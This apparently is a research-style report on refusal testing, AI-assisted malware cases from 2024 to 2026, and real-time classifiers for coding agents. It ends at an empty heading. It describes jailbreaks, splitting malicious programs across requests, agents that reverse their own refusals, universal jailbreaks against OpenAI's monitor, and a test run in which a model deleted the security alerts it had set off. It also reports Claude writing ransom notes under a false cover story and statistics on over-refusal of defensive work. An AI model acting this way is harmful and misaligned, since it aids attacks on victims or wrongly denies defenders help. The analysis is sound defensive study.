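OpenAI changed the aim of its safety training when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to choose between full help and flat refusal makes its response depend on a guess about the user's intent, and that this guess is least reliable in dual-use fields such as cybersecurity. They instead trained models to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy. A person who asks about a type of attack might get an explanation and some defensive measures, but no working code.

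The researchers found that this made models more helpful and made the remaining failures less severe. The approach suits questions better than programming tasks, because an explanation can be useful while staying general, but a customer who asks an agent for a program generally wants one that runs. An agent can sometimes write a limited program, such as a load tester that works only on the user's own machine, but many requests have no harmless partial version.

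Partial answers also make scoring harder, because a grader that looks for refusal wording can pass a response that declines a request but still helps with it. In its election tests, Anthropic saw one of its models repeatedly refuse to build a list of fabricated campaign supporters while describing, in prose, how someone could construct one.

### Anthropic's test in Claude Code

Anthropic publishes the test closest to this report's subject. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes the test's current form. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards, while Anthropic offers Mythos to customers it has vetted.

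Of the test's 122 prompts, 61 break the usage policy. Anthropic's examples are creating malware, writing code for DDoS attacks and developing monitoring software that its targets haven't agreed to. The other 61 are sensitive but permitted, including running tools that map a network, testing websites for vulnerabilities and analyzing the output of a penetration test.

Each model gets the standard Claude Code tools and system prompt (the instructions the product gives the model before the user types anything). Anthropic runs every prompt ten times, for 610 runs on each side and 1,220 in all. It leaves out extra safeguards that the real product may have, such as classifiers, to find out what the model does by itself.

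The September card gives percentages for four models. The counts in brackets below follow from them.

| Model | Refused prohibited requests | Prohibited runs not refused | Helped with permitted requests | Permitted runs without success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% (551 of 610) | 59 | 98.4% (600 of 610) | 10 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% (510 of 610) | 100 | 99.7% (608 of 610) | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% (553 of 610) | 57 | 96.9% (591 of 610) | 19 |
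| Mythos 5 | 90.7% (553 of 610) | 57 | 99.0% (604 of 610) | 6 |

All four models in the table help with nearly all the permitted work, so fears that refusal training would make agents useless for security have not come true on these prompts. They also fail to refuse a meaningful share of plainly prohibited requests, even when the requests make no attempt to trick them. The best model, on its own, lets through about one in eleven runs of prohibited requests.

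Opus 5 was the most inclined to help. It failed on only two permitted runs but did not refuse 100 prohibited ones. Sonnet 5 was the most cautious, failing on 57 permitted runs and not refusing 19 prohibited ones. Some trade-off is probably unavoidable, since a model that more readily assumes good intent will more often be wrong about malicious users. But the size of the trade-off varies by model. Mythos 5 refused exactly as many prohibited runs as Sonnet 5 and had a third as many failures on permitted work, so it was better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

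### What the 59 failures could mean

Repeating each prompt ten times makes the test more informative only if readers know how the failures are distributed. Anthropic reports only the total, so Mythos 5.1's 59 failures could have come from six prompts that it carried out almost every time, or from 59 prompts that it carried out once in ten attempts.

The difference matters if a user repeats a request. If six prompts account for nearly all the failures, a person with one of the other 55 requests gains little by repeating it. If instead every prompt has the same 9.7% chance of getting through, and attempts are independent, someone who makes the same request ten times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual distribution is presumably somewhere in between. In the real product, repeated attempts also give the classifiers and account reviewers more chances to detect the user, but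 this test excludes those safeguards by design.

The distribution also determines how seriously to take the gap between models. If the runs are independent, each percentage has a margin of error of a little over two points, and Opus 5 is worse at refusing than Mythos 5.1. If a model nearly always responds to the same prompt in the same way, the test has closer to 61 independent observations than 610, and the margin is around seven points, about as large as the gap between the two models. Both models faced the same prompts, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than these margins suggest. The difference between 90.3% and 90.7% is two runs, which is too small to be meaningful.

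Results for each category would be even more useful. Malware, DDoS code and monitoring software share one figure, so a model could score well overall while doing badly in one category. If, for example, ten of the 61 prompts concerned monitoring software and all of Mythos 5.1's failures were among them, the model would have failed to refuse in 59% of those runs, and the table would still show 90.3%.

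There is some reason to suspect an imbalance, because the rule on monitoring software depends on consent, which can't be determined from the code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in separate tests of long conversations, the model handled tracking and surveillance worse than Opus 5 did, but biological weapons better. Those conversations weren't coding tasks, so this is only weak evidence. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing three percentages instead of one, without revealing anything about the prompts.

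### The test from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic was already running a Claude Code test of this kind in November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. According to the news report *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, the model refused all 150 malicious requests in a different coding test. In Claude Code, it refused only about 78% of requests for malware, DDoS code and covert monitoring software.

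The same model, in the same month, therefore got a perfect refusal score on one test in the system card and a fairly poor one on another. The 150 requests may have been more blatant, or the Claude Code setting may have made the model more willing to comply. Whatever the cause, the difference is a good reason to distrust any perfect score on a single set of prompts, including GPT-5-Codex's.

The later cards show uneven progress. When Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reported that the new model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on the coding and computer-use safety tests. Opus 5, released in July, refused less than either Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in the September comparison.

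Some of the rise from 78% in November 2025 to 90.3% in September 2026 is probably improvement, but only figures from the same table are safe to compare. Anthropic updates the test between releases and warns that results for older models vary from card to card as a result.

Opus 5.5 followed on September 22 and moved further in the same direction as Opus 5. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, it helped most often with dual-use and benign security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. If those models again included Opus 5, Opus 5.5 refused malicious tasks less often than Opus 5, whose refusal rate had been 83.6% three weeks earlier.

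Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioral audit. The audit runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios and checks for many kinds of bad conduct, including deception, acting outside its limits and cooperating with a malicious user. A model can be honest, careful with other people's files and obedient to its instructions, and still be too willing to help someone build a botnet.

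Anthropic may be content to rely more on classifiers outside the model than on the model's own refusals. It temporarily gave those classifiers a wider safety margin for Opus 5.5, which causes more false alarms. If they reliably stop malicious requests, the model's low refusal rate is less of a risk. But Anthropic doesn't describe that rate as a deliberate choice, and the Claude Code figures don't measure how well the model and classifiers work together, because the classifiers are switched off during the test.

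### Other tests rank the same models differently

The September 1 card includes a second test of malicious use, in which the agent operates a computer through its screen or command line. The 112 tasks cover three areas: surveillance and unauthorized data collection, harmful content, and scaled abuse (doing something harmful in bulk). Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 each refused 85.71% (all but 16), and Sonnet 5 refused 84.68%.

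Opus 5 refused least in the Claude Code test and most in the computer-use test. Anthropic also found in its behavioral audit that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorization it can't verify. This is consistent with the computer-use result but not with the Claude Code one.

One explanation is that the models recognize different warning signs. Opus 5 might recognize a task as harmful when it visibly involves collecting a stranger's data, but treat a request for code that could do the same thing as ordinary programming. The published figures can't confirm this, but they are a reason not to choose a model for its safety based on one table. A company that lets an agent both write programs and operate a computer should check the results for both.

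### What refusals cost legitimate users

In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 failed to help with 1.6% of permitted requests and failed to refuse 9.7% of prohibited ones. The lower rate can still affect more people, because far more people ask for help with legitimate security tasks than with crimes. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 security requests resembling those in the test, and 1% are malicious. At Mythos 5.1's rates, it would refuse 903 of the 1,000 malicious requests and fail to help with about 1,600 of the 99,000 legitimate ones, so most of the requests it didn't help with would be legitimate.

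Under the same assumptions, moving from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 would stop about 70 more malicious requests and refuse about 2,800 more legitimate ones. Whether blocking one malicious request justifies refusing about 40 legitimate ones depends on what the malicious user would have done. Many people would say it does if the result would have been a school's stolen passwords or a hospital's locked records. It looks unjustified for an unoriginal program that the person could have downloaded in five minutes, but a refusal rate counts all these cases equally.

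The 1% figure is invented, and an ordinary programmer asking for an ordinary program will almost never be refused. Refusals mainly affect the small group whose work is close to what the models are meant to refuse, and outside research suggests that this group can be affected more than Anthropic's table implies. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect a network against professional attackers. All the work was defensive, and the organizers had approved it.

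Models refused requests that contained security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral language, which suggests that the models were responding partly to vocabulary. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help hardening systems, which means closing off weak points before an attacker finds them. Those rates are very high for tasks that defenders should be able to do at least as well as attackers.

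These results are compatible with Anthropic's 97% to 99.7%, because the models and prompts were different. Anthropic's published examples of permitted prompts are network mapping, website testing and reading test output, which are standard work for a penetration tester. None involves handling live malware, a task on which Campbell and colleagues found some of the worst over-refusal. The choice of permitted prompts can inflate a model's results as much as the choice of prohibited ones.

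### Independent tests of coding agents

Outside researchers have also continued to test models' refusals. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (Li et al., 2025) tested 29 models on 320 malicious programming requests. The models rejected 61% on average, compared with 29% across both parts of RMCBench a year earlier. The prompts and models were different, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but an improvement is plausible because developers had begun to train specifically against malware in the meantime. When the requests came with known jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), the average rejection rate fell to 40%.

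Those were chat models, but *Breaking the Code* (Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models inside coding agents and checked whether the resulting programs ran, which most refusal tests don't do. Its requests were adversarial and harder to refuse than Anthropic's. With an empty project folder, the agents accepted 61% of the requests, but only 27% led to code that ran from start to finish, so the refusal rate alone would have overstated the harm. Results were worse when the project already contained files, with the most capable models accepting nearly every request. This agrees with what RMCBench had found about requests that come with code.

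The most important finding is that putting a model inside an agent made the attacks succeed 1.6 times as often as against the model alone. The model often refused at first, then reversed its refusal in a later step of planning or tool use. The loop that lets an agent recover from errors also seems to lead it to work around its own refusals. A test that records only the first reply would count such a run as a refusal, so graders have to follow an agent to the end of its task.

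Even that is not enough if a user splits the task across several requests. Most programs consist of parts that are harmless on their own. One part might list files, another encrypt them and a third send a message to a server, all of which backup software also does. Anthropic presents its 122 prompts one at a time and reports no results for prohibited programs requested in pieces.

Wahed and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called *MOCHA*, which splits malicious programs across several turns of a conversation. Models that write code were persistently vulnerable, more so over several turns than in one. Training on the benchmark's examples raised rejection rates on other researchers' tests by up to 32.4% without making the models worse at programming, so at least part of the weakness comes from a gap in the training data.

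Better training has limits here because a model usually has access only to the current conversation, not to what the same customer requested last week or what another company's model has already written for them. Catching a project assembled from separate requests like these requires account monitoring, which is also the source of much of what the public knows about actual misuse.

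## Reported cases of malware and attack tools written with AI, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts that it linked to five state-backed hacking groups, two of them Chinese and the others Iranian, North Korean and Russian. It was the first time the company had publicly reported such bans. The groups had used its models mostly for routine work, such as translating technical papers, researching companies and drafting messages that could be used for phishing. Some also wanted help with short scripts or asked how malware avoids detection. OpenAI judged that its models gave the hackers little they couldn't get from ordinary tools.

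Developers have responded to later misuse in much the same way. They ban the accounts involved, pass technical details to other companies and decide how much to tell the public in a threat report. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks, although many ran scams or propaganda and wrote no malware.

### A novice, a seller and a two-hour delay

Anthropic's March 2025 threat report, *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*, describes a person with limited coding skills who wanted tools for remote access and for doxing (exposing people's private details). The person used Claude to turn a simple script generator into a program with a graphical interface that produced malware designed to get past security software. Anthropic banned the account and could not confirm that anyone had used the malware on a victim.

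A much more skilled user in the same report was collecting leaked passwords for internet-connected security cameras and building a system to break into the cameras with them. Some of the tasks, such as tidying up a web-scraping tool, were dual-use, but Anthropic banned the user because of the project's overall purpose.

By August 2025, there was stronger evidence that criminals were selling code written with Claude. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who had advertised ransomware on dark-web forums since at least January. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding malicious programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed the program when it broke, without Claude. The seller said the products were for education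 and research, but advertised them on criminal forums. Anthropic banned the account and added ways to detect people uploading, modifying or generating malware. Anthropic identified the sales posts but no buyers or victims.

Another malware author in the August report, a Russian speaker, knew Windows well but left most of the programming to Claude. Anthropic found this person with Clio, its tool for summarizing conversations in bulk. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public site that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and Britain, so the program may already have been in use. A ban can prevent later versions but can't recall copies already distributed, and a review that took more than a few hours would have been too late to stop the first version.

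### Extortion through Claude Code

The largest case in the August report involved one criminal who, in about a month, used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin and threatened to publish the stolen data, but did not lock anyone's files.

The criminal used Claude Code at almost every step. It looked for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal break in, and wrote and disguised malware. It then sorted the stolen records, analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote the ransom notes.

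The criminal had given the agent a standing cover story that the work was authorized security testing. Claude couldn't check that claim, which explains why it scanned networks but not why it wrote ransom notes. The notes set a deadline and threatened to sell the victim's donor list, which no penetration test would involve. By that stage Claude had strong evidence of a crime, but it continued.

Anthropic says its investigators found this operation through ad hoc threat hunting, in which they look for misuse themselves, rather than through an automatic alarm. The company banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this type of activity and shared technical details with partners. Investigators used the same kind of search to find a Chinese group that had used Claude over nine months in a campaign against Vietnamese targets and had apparently broken into major telecommunications companies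 and government databases.

Automated account monitoring worked against a North Korean group known for hiding malware in fake job interviews. On October 22, 2024, the group opened four accounts from internet addresses that other companies had already linked to it. Anthropic's systems banned two of the accounts before the group entered any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. Anthropic considers this a success, but the campaign continued elsewhere. By August 2025, outside researchers had counted more than 140 victims and several new kinds of malware.

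### The gray zone

OpenAI's October 2025 report describes three malware cases, and in all of them the models refused openly malicious requests. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator wanted a remote-access trojan and programs to steal passwords, and got around the refusals by asking for components. Each component had some innocent use. Code that reads a browser's saved passwords, for instance, could belong to a password manager. OpenAI believes the operator assembled the components elsewhere.

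OpenAI places this activity in its "gray zone". Many of the requests are exactly what they appear to be, and a model that refused them would also refuse ordinary programmers. Unlike jailbreaks, the requests do not disguise a forbidden one.

Some of the most useful evidence against these operators came from outside ChatGPT, and without it their programming questions might not have exposed them. The Russian speaker had posted about the work in a Telegram channel used by criminals. A Korean-language group, whose accounts each stuck to one narrow subject, resembled hackers whom the security firm Trellix had tied to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. Someone in a Chinese-language group had registered an account with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. OpenAI disabled all these accounts.

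In June 2025, OpenAI reported a case it named ScopeCreep, involving Russian-speaking malware developers. They opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single session to make one small improvement to their program, according to Cybersecurity Help's news report *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. This leaves each account with almost no history to review, so investigators have to recognize that seemingly unrelated accounts are being used to develop the same program.

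OpenAI's statement that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" is therefore not very reassuring, even if it is true. The model would have received a perfect score on a refusal test for these conversations, but the operators still obtained working code.

OpenAI's next two reports contain no malware cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, covers romance scams, fake law firms, attempts at social engineering and covert propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers only propaganda. The absence of malware cases probably reflects what OpenAI chose to publish, since malware authors are unlikely to have stopped using ChatGPT.

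The February report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. Malware authors can likewise use another company's model, or a downloadable one that nobody monitors.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks by a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the attacks succeeded, as The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported. Anthropic banned the accounts and added defenses to flag similar attacks.

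The operators had told Claude that they were a security firm carrying out defensive tests. The extortionist had made much the same false claim of authorization earlier in the year, in another of the most serious cases of 2025.

*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That estimate is Anthropic's, and outsiders can't check it. Several security researchers complained at the time that the company had published none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had made things up during the campaign, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators could not trust its results without checking them.

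The campaign involved little new software. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by the Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), reports that the group connected Claude Code to existing open-source tools for penetration testing. The paper gives the group the highest possible risk score, 100, even though dozens of medium-risk users used about as many attack techniques. The group stood out because the agent linked the steps and decided what to do next. A ban on unauthorized access covers this activity, most of which a ban on writing malware would have missed.

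### What Google and Cisco found

Google has more sources of evidence about attacks than a company that only sells access to a model. It can review the use of its Gemini models, and its security staff also investigate break-ins and analyze malware they recover from victims. This work lets them find AI-written code that came from another developer's model.

Google's assessments became more serious over time, but not steadily. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from November, reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains and were using malware that calls an AI model while it runs. The February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), again stressed productivity, including in malware development.

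The May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reports that criminals planned to break into many systems at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google's analysts have high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the program to exploit it. They base this on the program's textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. They don't think the model was Gemini, so Google had no account to ban. It told the software's maker about the flaw instead, which may have stopped the attack before it began.

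Google's analysts also found that hackers with suspected links to Russia had attacked Ukrainian organizations with malware that an AI model had padded with pointless code. One program checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time, presumably to look like a routine administrative script. Having AI write this padding saves an attacker some typing but does not seem to give them a new ability.

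In September, the same group reported that criminals who had broken into an organization's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Two months later, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant described a framework that wrote and launched its own exploits with no human involved, according to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The framework attacked flaws that already had fixes, which works against anyone who has not yet installed them.

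*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes a rarer kind of evidence, prompt logs that Cisco collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, among other applications. Anthropic's threat reports are the most detailed about coding agents, but attackers also use other companies' products.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes several hacking operations in which Claude wrote the tools and helped use them, as well as cases of propaganda, fraud and surveillance.

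| Who used Claude | What they built | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Windows malware, a phishing platform, and agents that rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it | Targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Systems that searched 1.8 million Android apps for exposed passwords and keys | Stole over a terabyte of data from one technology company |
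| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | Custom malware, and exploits for security and network products | Targeted about 50 organizations and stole student data from one |
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | A scanner for exposed keys, an exploit for websites, and a search engine for stolen personal data | Got inside at least 14 political, media and related organizations |

The first of these is the most worrying for people who defend networks. Antivirus companies have long relied on attackers having to rework malware by hand once a product recognizes it. The Russian-speaking group's agents watched for detections and kept changing the program until security products no longer detected it. Anthropic warns that attackers could now, "at least in theory", do this faster than defenders can respond. Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July, which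 makes this case better corroborated than most.

Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that these groups used. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because Fable had been generally available only since June and monitoring is most likely to miss careful attackers.

### Almost no denial-of-service cases

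None of the cases so far involves a denial-of-service tool. The closest is a failed attempt described in Google's January 2025 study of how attackers used Gemini. A user pasted in a publicly available jailbreak and asked for a DDoS program, Gemini declined, and the user gave up.

Aggregate figures don't show how often people use AI to write denial-of-service tools. Guru and colleagues sorted the activity of 832 banned accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' methods. The catalog's "impact" category, which includes denial of service along with destroying and encrypting data, made up only 2.8% of the activity they observed. But that figure covers attacks that people carried out or prepared with the model's help, and someone who only wrote a flooding tool might be counted under malware development instead.

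The most likely reason so few cases of AI-written denial-of-service tools have been reported is that people don't need AI to get them. Basic flooding programs have been free to download for decades, and websites rent out attacks to customers who can't program. It is harder to get enough machines to send the traffic than to get the code. Publication choices probably matter too, since Anthropic reports its most notable and novel cases, which would leave out an ordinary flooding tool. Refusals may also work unusually well here, but one discouraged Gemini user is weak evidence for that.

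### New ability or more speed?

Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn different conclusions from similar cases. Anthropic argued in August 2025 that people with few technical skills were producing ransomware that would once have taken years of training. A year later it wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals. In October 2025, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new abilities. It said the Chinese-language group gained more fluent phishing messages, faster routine code and quicker repairs when something failed.

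OpenAI and Anthropic disagree partly because they measured different things. OpenAI asked whether its models had supplied anything that attackers couldn't find in public sources, while Anthropic asked whether the user could have done the work alone. The British seller's ransomware used methods that other programmers had already published, so Claude added nothing by OpenAI's standard. It still added nearly everything by Anthropic's, because the seller apparently couldn't have combined those methods into a working program alone.

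Anthropic inferred the seller's apparent lack of skill from the conversations, and nobody observed the seller trying to work without Claude. A person who constantly asks elementary questions is probably a beginner, but experienced programmers also hand tedious work to an agent. Even a beginner could have bought ransomware from other criminals or used the leaked source code of several well-known strains, so the increase in harm may be smaller than the increase in skill. Claude's help would still add some harm, because antivirus products recognize old programs more easily and a new seller adds to the supply.

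It is easier to show that AI made attacks faster, because that doesn't require guessing what a person could have done without it. The credential theft that Google described took under six hours. Anthropic recorded a ShinyHunters affiliate going from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Not all the people in these cases were beginners. One of the Chinese-speaking hackers had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The Russian-speaking group's methods and targets were consistent with a state intelligence operation.

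If attacks become fast enough, smaller targets can also become worth attacking. A small charity is a poor target when a break-in takes a criminal a week, but a worthwhile one if an agent can do most of the work overnight, even though no step in the attack is new.

OpenAI's finding of no new abilities looks weaker for 2026 than it did in October 2025. Google's zero-day case suggests that a model helped find a flaw that nobody had reported. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw, and the exploit worked on at least four websites. The Chinese-speaking group's agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, although many of these may not turn out to be real. Most attacks still depended on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices that nobody had updated. Anthropic concludes that the economics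 of attacks have changed more than the techniques.

On balance, the published cases suggest that AI makes already capable people much faster. They suggest that it also helps some novices, but how much is uncertain, and the evidence for this depends more on the AI developer's judgment of what those novices could do.

### What monitoring catches

Guru and colleagues give the best overview of who gets caught. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. About two-thirds of the users (560) had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code. Only 54 had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, so far more users wanted help preparing for an attack than during one.

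The users' risk scores hardly depended on whether they worked through Claude Code, the ordinary chat window or a direct connection to the model. This seems to contradict the idea that a coding agent helps a wrongdoer more than a chatbot does, but the comparison includes only users whom Anthropic banned and whose behavior its researchers could classify. This selection could hide a real difference, because a would-be attacker who got nowhere with the chatbot might never have entered the sample.

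The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this mainly as a sign that attackers are doing more dangerous things with AI, but they allow that better detection may have contributed. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic banned during the year and for which the researchers had enough detail, so it can't be used to calculate how common misuse is.

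*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an independent public database, has similar limits. It listed 289 reported attacks by November 17, 2026, including 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026. Its compilers stress that it counts only published reports of attacks. They consider the use of AI confirmed in 146 cases, and only 57 of the 289 were reported by two or more independent publishers. AI assisted a human in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25.

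Published cases cover only misuse that someone noticed. They omit people who asked for ransomware and gave up after a refusal, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are. They also omit people who got the ransomware and were never caught, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. Published cases give no basis for estimating the size of either group. The reports do show that refusals failed repeatedly, even for requests as blatant as ransom notes, and that account monitoring stopped some of the people whom refusals had not.

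Threat reports also leave out users who were banned by mistake, such as malware analysts, because the reports cover only accounts that the developer still believes were malicious.

Account bans are also less effective against attackers who use other people's accounts, as many did by 2026. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use the model and charge the customer for it. In Anthropic's systems, the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, who were also paying for it. The hacktivist's software switched automatically among a supply of stolen keys, so blocking one would have made little difference.

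## Classifiers that block requests in real time, February to September 2026

A classifier can act sooner than an account ban because it scans a conversation as it happens and can cut off a reply before the user receives it. It also scans traffic from stolen API keys, which gives some protection against attackers whom account reviews would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic already used classifiers to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. In 2026, as their models became much better at hacking, they built similar systems for cybersecurity.

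### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A High model removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

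One of the tests involves breaking into simulated company networks. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. In one scenario it set off too many security alerts, found a key in a log file, used the key to get into the alert system, and deleted the alerts.

OpenAI monitors the model with a two-tier system. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the exchange into a category, such as low-risk dual-use, high-risk dual-use or harmful action. Working malware and password theft count as harmful actions. OpenAI uses the results to block answers, send some risky traffic to a less capable model, and keep a record of each account's behavior.

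The reasoning model made many mistakes on hard cases. OpenAI's experts labeled a set that included borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. In this set, the monitor caught 88.8% of the assistant responses it should have flagged, but only 24.1% of its flags on responses were correct. For users' prompts, it caught 77.8%, and 37.1% of its flags were correct. Everyday requests are easier to classify, but far fewer of them are harmful, so the share of correct flags in everyday traffic could be higher or lower.

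OpenAI chose to catch more misuse even though this meant more false alarms. It acknowledged that false alarms can hurt security as well as convenience, since reviewers may take longer to find a real attacker in a long queue of innocent users.

Attackers could also get past the monitor. In 3,526 hours of testing, hired testers found six universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that worked on every prohibited request in the test, and 132 confirmed cases that the monitor failed to block. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI still released the model, judging that such techniques took a lot of effort to find and that its other safeguards would limit the damage, though ten hours is little effort for a state-backed group.

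OpenAI built this system mainly to counter sustained, damaging campaigns, which it distinguished from "conventional cyber abuse", including basic malware and opportunistic ransomware. A beginner's request for a password stealer still falls under the category of harmful actions, but the capability threshold that prompted the new monitor concerned much more ambitious attackers.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

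Anthropic introduced blocking at about the same time. Its Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models had a classifier that blocked hacking requests, which Opus 4.6 lacked. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, had a much stricter version.

The reason was a large jump in models' ability to write exploits. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test in which models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, while Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4%. Anthropic wanted to sell the model to the public for ordinary work without making this skill available.

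Anthropic's system has two stages. The first is a probe, a small piece of software trained to detect patterns in the model's activations, which are long lists of numbers that a language model produces as it processes text. Certain patterns tend to accompany certain subjects. The model computes the activations anyway, so reading them takes little extra computation, and Anthropic can run the probe on all traffic.

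If the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to the second stage, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The system then uses the results from both the probe and the classifier to decide whether to block the conversation. Running the classifier on every message would be slow and take a lot of compute, and the probe alone would be too crude, so the classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe flags.

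To train the classifier, Anthropic began with examples of prohibited exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. Automated attackers then tried to get past the system. Anthropic added their attempts to the training data and repeated the process. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks by agents because these make widespread abuse possible.

An agent can do a lot of work before a classifier blocks it. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of the attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A browser exploit may be far from finished at that point, but an agent could complete a simple harmful program in fewer turns. Anthropic's figure doesn't show how quickly the safeguards would flag such a program.

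Classifiers also have more material to check when a model works as an agent. On Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. This helps when a request sounds innocent but the project is malware, though a single file can also trigger a block during innocent work.

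### What happens to a blocked request

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's own apps, the app sends it to a weaker model, at first Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Customers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they have turned on this fallback. Anthropic found that the classifiers fired so consistently on its hacking tests that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them. It concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no advantage over the older model.

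That conclusion is about new abilities, and many of the people in the published misuse cases didn't need them. Opus 4.8 also has classifiers, but they are weaker than Fable 5's. Anthropic used an automated attacker to try to get the models to complete tasks that included developing ransomware and worms (malware that spreads by itself). The tasks were chosen so that models like Opus 4.6 could usually complete them. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, Opus 4.8 57% and Opus 4.7 73%. Someone who wants ordinary ransomware therefore has more reason to use an Opus model than to attack Fable 5.

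### Outside tests of Fable 5

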